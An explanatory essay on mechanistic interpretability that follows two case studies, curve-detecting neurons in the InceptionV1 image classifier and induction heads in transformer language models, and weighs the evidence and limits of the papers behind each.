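# Curve detectors and induction heads as case studies in reverse-engineering neural networks

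## The two networks and what was found in them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network performs well at some task, but the people who ran the training usually don't know how the resulting program works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Its practitioners compare this to reverse-engineering compiled software, where an engineer has only the machine code and wants to recover something like the readable source.

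Curve detectors and induction heads are the field's standard demonstrations that neural networks can be reverse-engineered. Curve detectors are neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved edges, and induction heads are components of language models that continue a pattern when it starts to repeat. The two networks have little in common, and much of what researchers could show in each case depended on the network's design.

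### InceptionV1 and its curve detectors

InceptionV1 was entered in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of weights and produces a score for each category. It set the state of the art that year. The network was old by 2020, when the work on curves appeared, but it was convenient to study because it has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small, patient group to go through.

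A neuron in this network is a short calculation. It multiplies numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if that is positive and zero if it is not. In a convolutional layer the network repeats the same calculation at every position in the image, which is why Chris Olah, a researcher who figures in everything that follows, could describe such a network in *Conv Nets* (2014) as one that uses many identical copies of the same neuron. Written out, the output of a neuron at position (x, y) is

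a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

where b is a constant and the sum runs over every neuron c in the previous layer and every offset (i, j) inside a small window, often 3×3 or 5×5. The window moves across the image and the weights stay the same wherever it lands. Layer 3b, where the main curve detectors sit, has 480 different neurons, each with a copy at every point of a 28×28 grid.

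This arrangement makes the weights easier to read. The weights between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the layer before it form a small grid that a person can look at, with positive values where the earlier neuron excites the later one and negative values where it inhibits it. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, a reader also has to know what both neurons respond to before the grid means much, just as an engineer with a decompiled program has to work out what each variable holds before the instructions make sense.

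Researchers can obtain that knowledge for layers near the input. Neurons in the first layer connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so their weights can be viewed as small images, mostly of edges and colour contrasts. Once researchers have labelled those neurons, they can read the next layer's weights as arrangements of edges, then use the labels for those arrangements to interpret the layer after that. Only four layers lie between the pixels and 3b (three plain convolutional layers and layer 3a), and together with 3b they contain 1,056 neurons. To interpret a neuron near the end of the network in the same way, researchers would have to label thousands of earlier neurons, many of which are hard to label.

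*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a group of neurons in 3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron preferring a different orientation. A neuron that prefers an arch bulging upward, for example, responds strongly where the top of a rounded doorway crosses its part of the image. If the photograph is turned upside down, that neuron stops responding at that spot, and another that prefers the opposite curve becomes active. The layer has ten main curve detectors, which together cover the full circle of orientations. A group like this, whose neurons detect the same thing under a systematic change such as rotation, is called a neuron family. The definition of a curve detector excludes neurons that use curves to detect something else, such as a circle or a spiral, as well as neurons for straight lines or sharp corners.

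The training labels, it is worth remembering, were names of objects and dog breeds. No part of the training asked for curves.

### Transformers and their induction heads

The language models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary might contain 50,000 of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these networks in a way that has since become common, starting with the residual stream.

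Each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At the start this vector encodes only the token at that position. Each layer then reads from the vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and at any depth in the network it is simply a sum:

stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

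After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability. Since layers only add to the stream, a late layer can directly read what an earlier one wrote. A researcher can estimate how strongly the two interact by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix.

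The layers come in two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads working side by side, and what a head does is move information from one position to another. For position i its output is

Σ A(i, j) · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the stream at position j, the matrix W_V determines what the head extracts, and W_O determines how it writes the result. A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, which can be i itself or any earlier position. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that this share is large. A head uses different weights to calculate where it attends and what it moves, so researchers can study the two calculations separately.

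A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position's vector separately and moves no information between positions. Its neurons are broadly like those of a vision network, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues made little headway with these neurons, so they left the MLP layers out and trained small "attention-only" models with one or two layers. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers and used both types. They also set aside some details, such as a rescaling step between layers. This was a drastic simplification, and they called the missing MLP layers a major weakness of the work. But it removed almost every obstacle to analyzing the network algebraically. If the attention shares are held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, and the matrices along any route from input to prediction can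 be multiplied together.

A transformer with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one attention layer, a head can attend to an earlier token and raise the probability of seeing it again, but only where the general statistics of the language make the repetition plausible. Induction heads appear in models with two attention layers, where a head can use the output of a head in the layer below.

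When a text that has mentioned "Mr Dursley" reaches the word "Mr" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises its logit. The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) shows a head doing this on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where it predicts the recurring names "Dursley" and "Potters". Each name spans several tokens, so the head completes it piece by piece. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token in the text and contributes almost nothing.

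An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. This is why one-layer models have no induction heads. The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so an induction head can continue a random string of tokens when the string repeats, which a stored table of common word pairs could not do.

Researchers have also found induction heads in models far larger than the toy ones. Olsson and colleagues reported them in a model with 13 billion parameters, and *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied them in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models.

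Because the two architectures differ, the vision researchers studied neurons, and the language researchers studied heads and the matrices that connect them. InceptionV1 applies its cut-off at zero to each neuron individually, which gives some reason to treat a single neuron as a natural unit. In the residual stream, which has no such operation, one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single entry of the vector has no special standing.

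### Why begin with something so small?

The reasoning behind both projects is in *Zoom In*, an essay of March 2020 by a group then at OpenAI. Olah and colleagues put forward three claims there, which they labelled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
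- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a given orientation. Often a single neuron represents it, but the essay allows for any direction in a layer, meaning any weighted combination of the layer's neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that carries out an identifiable computation. In the transformer work, a circuit can also include attention heads, so a previous-token head and an induction head together make a circuit even though neither is a feature.

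Allowing features to be directions matters because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships and is hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme. They suspected that networks spread features across shared neurons to save space, which they called superposition. In their example, one layer of the network has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads its signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

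The third claim, universality, had the least support. The essay shows curve detectors in four architectures and describes this evidence as anecdotal. The other two claims could hold even if universality were false, but the research would be less useful because each network would have its own set of parts and need a new investigation.

Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some had argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that neurons which seemed to detect a meaningful object were really responding to something correlated with it. Olah and colleagues thought that arguments about whole networks could not settle this, because it is very hard to make precise, true statements about the behaviour of something so complicated. Claims about a circuit of a dozen neurons are easier to test, because someone who understands the circuit should be able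 to predict what changing its weights will do, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. But facts about a dozen neurons do not by themselves explain what the whole model does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, statements about whole models could be broken down into statements about circuits. The findings about small circuits can be judged separately from that hope.

Curve detectors were well suited to reverse-engineering. Nearly everyone already accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns edge detectors, and curve detectors are only a modest step beyond those, unlike neurons that detect dog heads. A computer can easily draw curves at any angle, radius or colour, so researchers can test a detector on thousands of them. The detectors are also close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections back to the pixels. Their computation is still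 not trivial, because finding curves reliably in ordinary photographs is hard for conventional software.

Both groups chose cases that were relatively easy to analyse. The curve detectors are an easy part of InceptionV1, a network that engineers built to win a contest, so success with them leaves open how much of the rest of the network is equally legible. The first induction heads came from two-layer models that the researchers had simplified for analysis, and we can't tell from those models alone whether the same mechanism operates, and matters, in models that people use.

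### Four papers and five kinds of evidence

Most of the original evidence comes from four papers. *Curve Detectors*, published in 2020 in the online machine learning journal Distill, describes how the neurons behave. On 30 January 2021, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published *Curve Circuits*, which explains how the network builds these neurons from simpler parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from the AI company Anthropic, introduced induction heads on 22 December 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, published on 8 March 2022, examined them in 34 models of many sizes.

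Olah is the only person whose name is on all four papers. He worked on the early analysis of the curve neurons at OpenAI, and the contribution notes in the *Framework* paper credit him with discovering induction heads. The two cases are therefore not independent tests of the approach by rival groups, so later work by outsiders carries extra weight.

The papers also differ in the scope of their claims. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Olsson and colleagues give six for a much broader claim, that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, by which they mean the way a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text. They describe the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models.

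The evidence for both findings comes from five methods. Researchers fed the networks chosen inputs, such as drawn curves or repeated strings of random tokens, and recorded the response. They worked out an algorithm from the weights. They rebuilt a mechanism to see whether it would behave like the learned one, as Cammarata and colleagues did with artificial curve neurons whose weights they set by hand. They removed or altered parts of a working network and measured what changed; the 2022 paper alone draws on more than 50,000 removals of attention heads. They also compared many networks, or one network at many points in its training, to see whether the same parts keep appearing and what else changes when they do.

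## How the neurons and heads respond to chosen inputs

The most direct way to find out what a part of a network does is to give the network an input and record how that part responds. Neuroscientists study vision this way, recording from a cell in an animal's brain while showing the animal bars and curves. The experiment is far easier on an artificial network, because a researcher can record any neuron on as many images as they like. They can also work backwards from a neuron to an image that excites it.

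The OpenAI group that studied the curve detectors focused mostly on one neuron, 3b:379 (neuron 379 in layer 3b). The group claimed that curve detectors respond to a wide variety of curves, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture (generality), that they have no meaningful second function (purity), and that together they cover every orientation (family). It also claimed that the neurons respond to the curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany curves, which is harder to settle just by showing the network images.

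### Working backwards to an image

Feature visualization produces an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly. The researcher starts with random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether a small change would raise or lower the neuron's output. They nudge each pixel in the direction that raises the output, then repeat these steps until the response is very high. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the network's weights, which stay fixed during feature visualization.

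For 3b:379, this procedure produces a curve at one orientation, with strongly contrasting colours on its two sides. The group then ran a version that produces several images and rewards differences between them. This version should produce a mixture of subjects for a polysemantic neuron, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For the curve neurons it produced only curves, which is good evidence that no other stimulus excites them about as much as curves do.

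An optimized image is weaker evidence about what else the neuron might respond to. The method finds an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, so a neuron that responds strongly to curves could also respond weakly to something quite different without the weaker response showing up in the image.

The images also show short lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, which nobody had predicted. The group called this combing, and it means that a plain curve is not quite the ideal stimulus for a curve detector. They offered several explanations but had no clear favourite. Many curves in photographs have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. The neurons might help to detect fur. The perpendicular lines might make the curve stand out more from its surroundings, or they might be a by-product of a shortcut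 in the way the network builds the detector.

### What the neuron does on ordinary photographs

To see the rest of the range, the group recorded 3b:379 on photographs from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set. Before negative values are set to zero, the neuron's average value is about −200. It is positive at about 11% of positions across the images. The frequency of positive values falls roughly exponentially as they get larger, so strong responses are very rare.

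The group sorted randomly chosen image patches by the value they produced, and the patches changed in an orderly way along the scale:

- The strongest responses came from curves that resembled the feature visualization.
- Weak positive responses came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise flawed.
- Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or patches with no arc, along with some curves about 45 degrees off.
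- The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

Many of the patches that excited the neuron most were pictures of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. A neuron's output is one number for the whole patch, so it doesn't show which part of the patch produced it. But the value before the cut-off is a sum of contributions from the neurons in the previous layer, so the group could calculate each contribution exactly. They used feature visualization again to turn these contributions into a picture, a technique they called visualizing attribution. For the clock images, the picture showed the curved rim.

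One member of the group then labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The group had drawn a fixed number of patches from each 100-unit band of activation so that rare strong responses would be well represented. The options were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and opposing curve (one more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation). The labels lined up well with the activations, with curves concentrated at the top of the scale and opposing curves at the bottom.

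However, many patches that excited the neuron carried neither of the two curve labels. When the group visualized attribution for these, they saw faint curves that the labeller had missed, and they suggested that 3b:379 was better at spotting curves than he was. After hundreds of patches, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. But using attribution as a check is partly circular, because the visualization shows what the neurons in layer 3a contributed, and some of those are curve detectors too. If they responded by mistake, the visualization would contain a curve even though the photograph did not.

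A second problem appeared when the group weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs. The strong responses, where the labels were cleanest, almost vanished from the chart. The neuron responded weakly or not at all to nearly all patches, seemingly including most of those labelled as curves. Some of this must be labelling error. If the labeller had wrongly marked one in a hundred of the patches that produced no response as a curve, those mistakes would far outnumber the genuine strong responses. For this reason the group declined to publish a precision-recall curve, which shows what share of a detector's detections are correct and what share of the real cases it finds.

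They used a different measure instead, the contribution to expected value. For each level of activation, this is the activation multiplied by its probability:

contribution of level a = a · p(a)

Under this measure, a response of 500 that occurs once in 10,000 cases counts as much as a response of 5 that occurs once in 100. The measure takes size into account because later layers multiply a neuron's output by their weights, so a response ten times as large has roughly ten times the effect, and a response of zero has none. If anything, the measure understates the importance of strong responses, since some parts of the network pass on only the largest value in a neighbourhood.

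By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The group attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. That may be right, but it is an assumption, and the labels came from one person who already knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. The data show that 3b:379 responds mainly to curves, which is consistent with the purity claim but doesn't establish it.

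### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

The remaining experiments changed the stimulus. In the first, the group rotated photographs that excited the curve neurons and recorded the responses of the whole family. Plotting every neuron's response against the angle gives a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's line has a single smooth hump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response falls, the next one's rises. Neurons that had merely memorized ten unrelated objects would not show this pattern.

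Photographs do not come with a record of the radius or orientation of the curves in them, so the group also drew curves at many orientations and curvatures and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map. These simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average response to the dataset. That is less unusual than it would be in a normal distribution, because the neurons' responses have a long tail, but it is still extreme. The drawings that excited each neuron most had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualization.

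The active region on the heat map is roughly a triangle, because a neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tight. A tight curve bends through many directions within the neuron's window, and a full circle contains them all, so a tightly curved stimulus is more likely to include a stretch that activates the neuron. A straight edge is in effect a curve of infinite radius, and the neurons respond to it weakly, within a narrow band of orientations.

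This response to edges raises the possibility that the neurons respond to any shape that points the right way, not just curves. The group tested this with drawings of angles, two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neurons responded to these along two distinct bands on the heat map. Each band marks the settings where one arm of the angle lies along the direction of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, because there the whole angle looks most like the curve. The group then rounded the corner in stages. Each rounder version produced a higher peak than the one before, and the space between the bands gradually filled in. So a curve excites the neuron more than the straight lines that approximate it. The group acknowledged that it couldn't test every possible shape, but angles were a sensible alternative to test.

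The researchers also varied properties that should not matter to a curve detector, filling in the shape on one side of the curve and changing the colours. The neurons kept responding to the same curves. This result and the wide range of radii the neurons tolerate are the best evidence that they detect curves in general, because the researchers changed one known property at a time.

The same heat maps also show thin wisps within the triangle where the response suddenly drops or jumps. Changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the detectors fragile and had seen the same fragility in other families, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer. They had varied only two properties of the drawings, and an image has many thousands of pixel values, so a deliberate search would probably find far worse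 disturbances. Generality therefore holds as a trend over many curves, but a prediction about any single image can be badly wrong.

### The missing orientations

The group drew radial tuning curves to compare whole families of neurons. The angle around the plot is the orientation of the stimulus, and the distance from the centre is the neuron's response, so each neuron appears as a petal. The petals of a complete family would leave no gaps around the circle.

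The plot for layer 3b has two large gaps at the top and some smaller ones at the bottom, at orientations where none of the ten main neurons responds strongly. Double curve detectors in the same layer partly explain the gaps. These neurons respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help cover those the main ten miss. The claim that the family covers every orientation therefore depends partly on neurons that fail the purity test, at least if purity means having one preferred orientation.

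Curve neurons in neighbouring layers are even less clean. Those in the third convolutional layer and in 3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. These weak responses, which the group called echoes, disappear by 3b. In the next layer, 4a, the neurons begin to look like object detectors. One of them, 4a:406, responds to upward-facing curves and also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. The group said that calling it a curve detector is a matter of judgment. They had picked the layer where that description fits best.

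Four years later a new method gave a different account of the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

Here x is the list of all the neurons' activations at one position, b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how active that feature is. During training, a penalty on the total activity keeps most of the f_i at zero for any given input. For layer 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as neurons and trained only on the branch where the curve detectors are concentrated. If the network spreads some features over several neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, this method might recover them.

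Gorton ran the same drawn-curve test on the features that the OpenAI group had run on the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps in the radial plot.

This analysis also split a double curve detector, mainly into three features, two that each responded to a single orientation and one that still responded to both. (The paper numbers the neuron 359 in the text and 349 in a caption.) Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature's strongest response shrank and those of the two single features grew, as one would expect if the two orientations were separate features that the neuron combined.

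Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic survey. The examples still show a limitation of the original study, because the OpenAI group tested neurons and so could only find curve detectors that were neurons.

### Are neurons the right units?

By late 2024 researchers had largely moved away from analysing individual neurons, as Gorton (2024) remarks in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. That paper introduces a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from many versions of each image, in this case 16 rotations and their mirror images. It takes the layer's activations for the original image and learns to predict the activations for all the others. Each feature therefore comes with a record of how it changes as the image rotates.

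In layer 3b, the method grouped features into clusters that largely matched the families the OpenAI researchers had drawn up by hand. It also separated curves from lines: a curve feature matched itself only after a 360-degree rotation, whereas a line feature matched itself after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down. This supports the claim that curve detectors are more than loosely tuned edge detectors, and the evidence doesn't depend on treating neurons as the unit of analysis.

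The extra curve detectors that the autoencoders found may not exist as separate parts of the network. Orientation is continuous, so an autoencoder with more features can divide it into narrower ranges. It would produce features for orientations between those of the ten neurons even if the network had no separate parts corresponding to them.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Nick Cammarata, who led the original curve papers, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragmented views of one object. When the layer is shown a drawn curve at a given angle, its activity is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the point moves and returns to where it started, tracing a closed loop that Fel and colleagues call the curve manifold. A neuron responds on one stretch of the loop, and an autoencoder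 feature responds on a shorter one.

To capture the loop whole, they trained a model whose basic unit is a block of directions that switch on together, where a sparse autoencoder's unit is a single direction. One block, with 16 dimensions to use, stayed active for curves at every orientation. They then broke its output m(θ), for a curve at angle θ, into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn:

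m(θ) = Σ (u_k cos kθ + v_k sin kθ)

where u_k and v_k are fixed vectors. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, 89% in all. The first distinguishes every direction, while the second is the same for a curve and its upside-down twin. It is easy to see how a neuron with one preferred angle could come out of this. Adding up cos(θ − θ₀), cos 2(θ − θ₀) and cos 3(θ − θ₀) gives a hump centred on θ₀, much like the hump in a curve neuron's tuning curve.

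The continuous account is attractive because it explains both why the neurons form a family and why the number ten has no special meaning. It is less certain that the network itself uses blocks as units, because a method will find whichever kind of unit it was built to find, whether blocks or single directions. Fel and colleagues support blocks by showing that they describe activations in fewer bits than single directions do, but they measured this on DINOv3, a newer vision model, and not on InceptionV1. InceptionV1 also applies a separate cut-off to each neuron, which is a reason to take its individual neurons seriously as units.

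The measurements on 3b:379 still hold, and the neuron responds to curves near one orientation as the OpenAI group described. In 2020 it looked like a complete part with its own function, but it now looks more like one of several neurons that each reflect a quantity the layer represents collectively.

### Repeating random tokens

An induction head needs a different kind of test, because a much cruder head could look similar on ordinary text, such as a page of Harry Potter. An induction head attends from a repeated word to whatever followed that word before. A cruder head might attend to any earlier token that often follows the current one. Given "Mr", it would attend to an earlier surname, even if that surname had not come after "Mr" in this text.

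Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help with such a sequence, and during the first pass nothing can predict the next token better than chance. From the second pass onwards, every token can be predicted perfectly, but only by finding the earlier copy and reading off what came next. The induction heads in their two-layer model attended to the right places. The researchers thought this was probably the hardest possible test, since the input was nothing like the text the model had learned from.

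That first paper had used the name "induction head" for a loose cluster of behaviours and mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues needed something stricter that would also work on large models, where reading the mechanism from the weights was impractical, so they turned the test into the definition. An induction head is a head that does two things on a repeated random sequence:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the present token.
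- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

After a correction in September 2022, the paper's definition of prefix matching describes tokens that were followed by the current token, which is backwards. The next sentence in the paper gives the intended meaning, that the head attends to the token induction would predict.

Each property has a score. For prefix matching, the researchers generate 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and rarest ones, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start-of-sequence token in front. They then measure how much of the head's attention goes from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. A score near 1 means that almost all of the attention goes to those tokens.

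To measure copying, they take a fresh sequence of 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into logits, ignoring the effect of later layers. They subtract the average, keep only the logits that the head raises, and calculate what share of the increase goes to the token the head is attending to. They then rescale this share to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the attended one. Both scores are averages over ten sequences.

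Both scores have flaws, but the one in the copying score matters more in practice. The prefix-matching sequence always repeats after 25 tokens, so a head that always attended to the position 24 places back, whatever the tokens, would also get a perfect score. This is a minor problem, because ordinary text would give a model no reason to learn such a head. In the copying test, the researchers forgot to include the start token, which induction heads normally attend to when they find no match. They reported that some heads that do prefix matching on real text scored anomalously low as a result, so a high copying score is more informative than a low one.

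Olsson and colleagues found that the heads' scores formed a continuum with no line between passing and failing, although one group scored far above chance. The division between this group and the rest was sharper in their small models than in their large ones. Some heads loosely matched several preceding tokens, whereas the simplest kind matches a single token exactly.

The definition is useful because anyone can apply it to any transformer. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used it to identify likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. But the definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so two heads that produce the behaviour in different ways both qualify.

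### Three heads in a large model

The definition is deliberately narrow, but Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads did much more than repeat text word for word. They looked for examples in their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model and described three heads that passed the random-token test and also behaved in interesting ways on meaningful text.

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
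|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The paper's table of scores puts the last head in layer 8, but its text puts it in layer 26.

When the researchers pasted the opening sentences of Harry Potter again after the first paragraph, the literal copying head predicted the repeated sentences in full.

The translation head received one sentence in English, then in French, then in German. As the model processed a translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. A plot of its attention on an exact repetition would show a straight diagonal line, but here the line was uneven because word order and the number of tokens differ between the languages. The general rule would be [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is similar in meaning to A and B\* to B.

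This head's copying score is only 0.20. Even when it attended to the right word, it did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, though on balance its direct effect favoured the correct words. The researchers guessed that later layers complete the translation, which would fit the low score because the copying test leaves those layers out.

The pattern-matching head was tested on invented text in which each line consists of two words and a number. The number is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit, so "blue pear" gets a 3 and "March snake" a 0. The text doesn't explain this code, so to predict the number for a new line, a model has to find earlier lines of the same type. The head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. With four types chosen at random, a head that spread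 its attention evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25% there. For "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish", which is the same type but shares no words with it, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word but is a different type.

These demonstrations are striking, especially because the same heads also copy random tokens. But the examples are anecdotal, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. The model has 1,600 heads (40 in each of 40 layers), and the researchers chose these three because they were interesting. The results show that an induction head can take part in translation or in learning a rule from examples, but not how many do.

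It is also uncertain whether these heads perform the abstract tasks in the same way as they copy. Olsson and colleagues suggested two possibilities. Literal copying might be a special case of a more general matching procedure, as "translating" English into English is repetition. Or a head might copy literally when it works from the raw tokens, and match meanings when earlier layers give it more abstract descriptions, such as ones that are similar for an English word and its French equivalent.

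### A graded stimulus and an exact one

Both groups used inputs that would never have appeared in training, testing the curve detectors with a bare curve on a blank background and the induction heads with a string of random tokens. They did this to remove the context that normally accompanies what they were testing, such as the numerals and hands on a clock or the surname after "Mr".

The two groups differed in how precisely they could define a correct response. A token either matches an earlier one or it doesn't, so a computer can score an induction head without human judgment. Curves, however, shade gradually into straight edges and corners. The researchers knew the radius and angle of each curve in the drawings, but for photographs they needed a person to decide what was a curve, and the neuron still responded to some images that he could no longer classify. This causes much of the uncertainty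 about the other 45% of the neuron's output. Scoring induction heads also requires judgment when Olsson and colleagues study translation and pattern matching, because someone has to decide which words are similar enough to count as a match.

"Curve Detectors" measures how 3b:379 responds to ordinary photographs, including its weak and puzzling responses, and quantifies how much of its output involves curves. The induction scores come entirely from random tokens, so a head could score 0.9 on both and still mostly do something else on ordinary text.

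## The curve-detection algorithm read from the weights

Recordings of 3b:379 show which images excite it, but not how the network produces the response. The explanation has to lie in the weights, since a neuron only adds up what it receives from the layer before. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported orderly and often symmetrical patterns in the weights between hidden layers, the layers between the pixels and the final scores. They could read these patterns as a method for finding curves, although the OpenAI group had expected a mess when they first looked at the weights.

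### Naming the neurons first

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) wrote that reverse-engineering a network requires understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them, and that neither step is easy. A weight between neuron 81 and neuron 379 can be read as part of an algorithm only once the reader knows that it connects a detector of small arches to a detector of large ones. Olah's group usually labeled each neuron with its feature visualization, because a computer can produce one for every neuron automatically.

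*Visualizing Weights* recommends looking at the weights between one pair of neurons at a time, which form a small grid. Layer 3a has 256 neurons and the curve detectors in 3b have a 5×5 window, so each curve detector has 256 of these grids, or 6,400 weights. The group generally looked at the inputs with the largest weights.

The network doesn't store these grids directly. The curve detectors sit in a branch that first squeezes the output of 3a into a much smaller set of intermediate neurons, and then applies the 5×5 window to those. The intermediate neurons are often polysemantic and hard to name, so the group skipped over them by multiplying the two sets of weights together:

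W(a → b; i, j) = Σ_k U(a → k) · V(k → b; i, j)

Here a is a neuron in layer 3a, b is a curve detector, k runs over the intermediate neurons, and (i, j) is a position in the window. U and V are the weights into and out of the intermediate neurons. The result is approximate because each intermediate neuron replaces negative values with zero, which the multiplication ignores.

### From edges to curves

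Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized *Curve Circuits* in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021. By his account, the network builds proto-lines from Gabor filters, lines and early curves from proto-lines, and curve detectors from lines and early curves.

A Gabor filter is a small striped pattern of weights that responds to an edge at one angle. Gabor filters make up much of the first layer. They usually come in pairs in which one is the negative of the other, so one responds to an edge that is dark on the left and the other to an edge that is dark on the right. Some neurons in the second layer add up several Gabor filters with similar angles, including both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark and depend less on its exact position. Each connection between these two layers is a single weight, because the second layer's window covers only one position.

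The third layer has a 3×3 window, so its neurons can combine edges at neighbouring positions into a shape. About a quarter of them are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes. Others respond to tiny curves made of short edge segments.

At each step from here on, a neuron that detects a simpler shape has positive weights along the tangent of the more complex shape. The tangent at a point on a curve is the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction. On an arch, the tangent is horizontal at the top, rises on the left shoulder and falls on the right. A detector for horizontal lines should therefore excite an arch detector from the top of its window, while detectors for the two diagonals excite it from the shoulders. Line detectors in the third layer feed the early curve detectors of 3a in this way.

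The early curve detectors then feed the full curve detectors in 3b. *Zoom In* shows the 5×5 grid of weights between an early and a full detector with the same orientation. The strong positive weights trace the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. At each point along the large curve, a smaller curve lying along it therefore excites the full detector. If the early detector's orientation is slightly different, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two detectors line up better. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve.

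The weights also explain why the neurons respond to drawn angles. A detector that gets part of its input from lines along the tangent should respond when one arm of an angle follows the tangent. The group described the weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of the algorithm rather than a second function.

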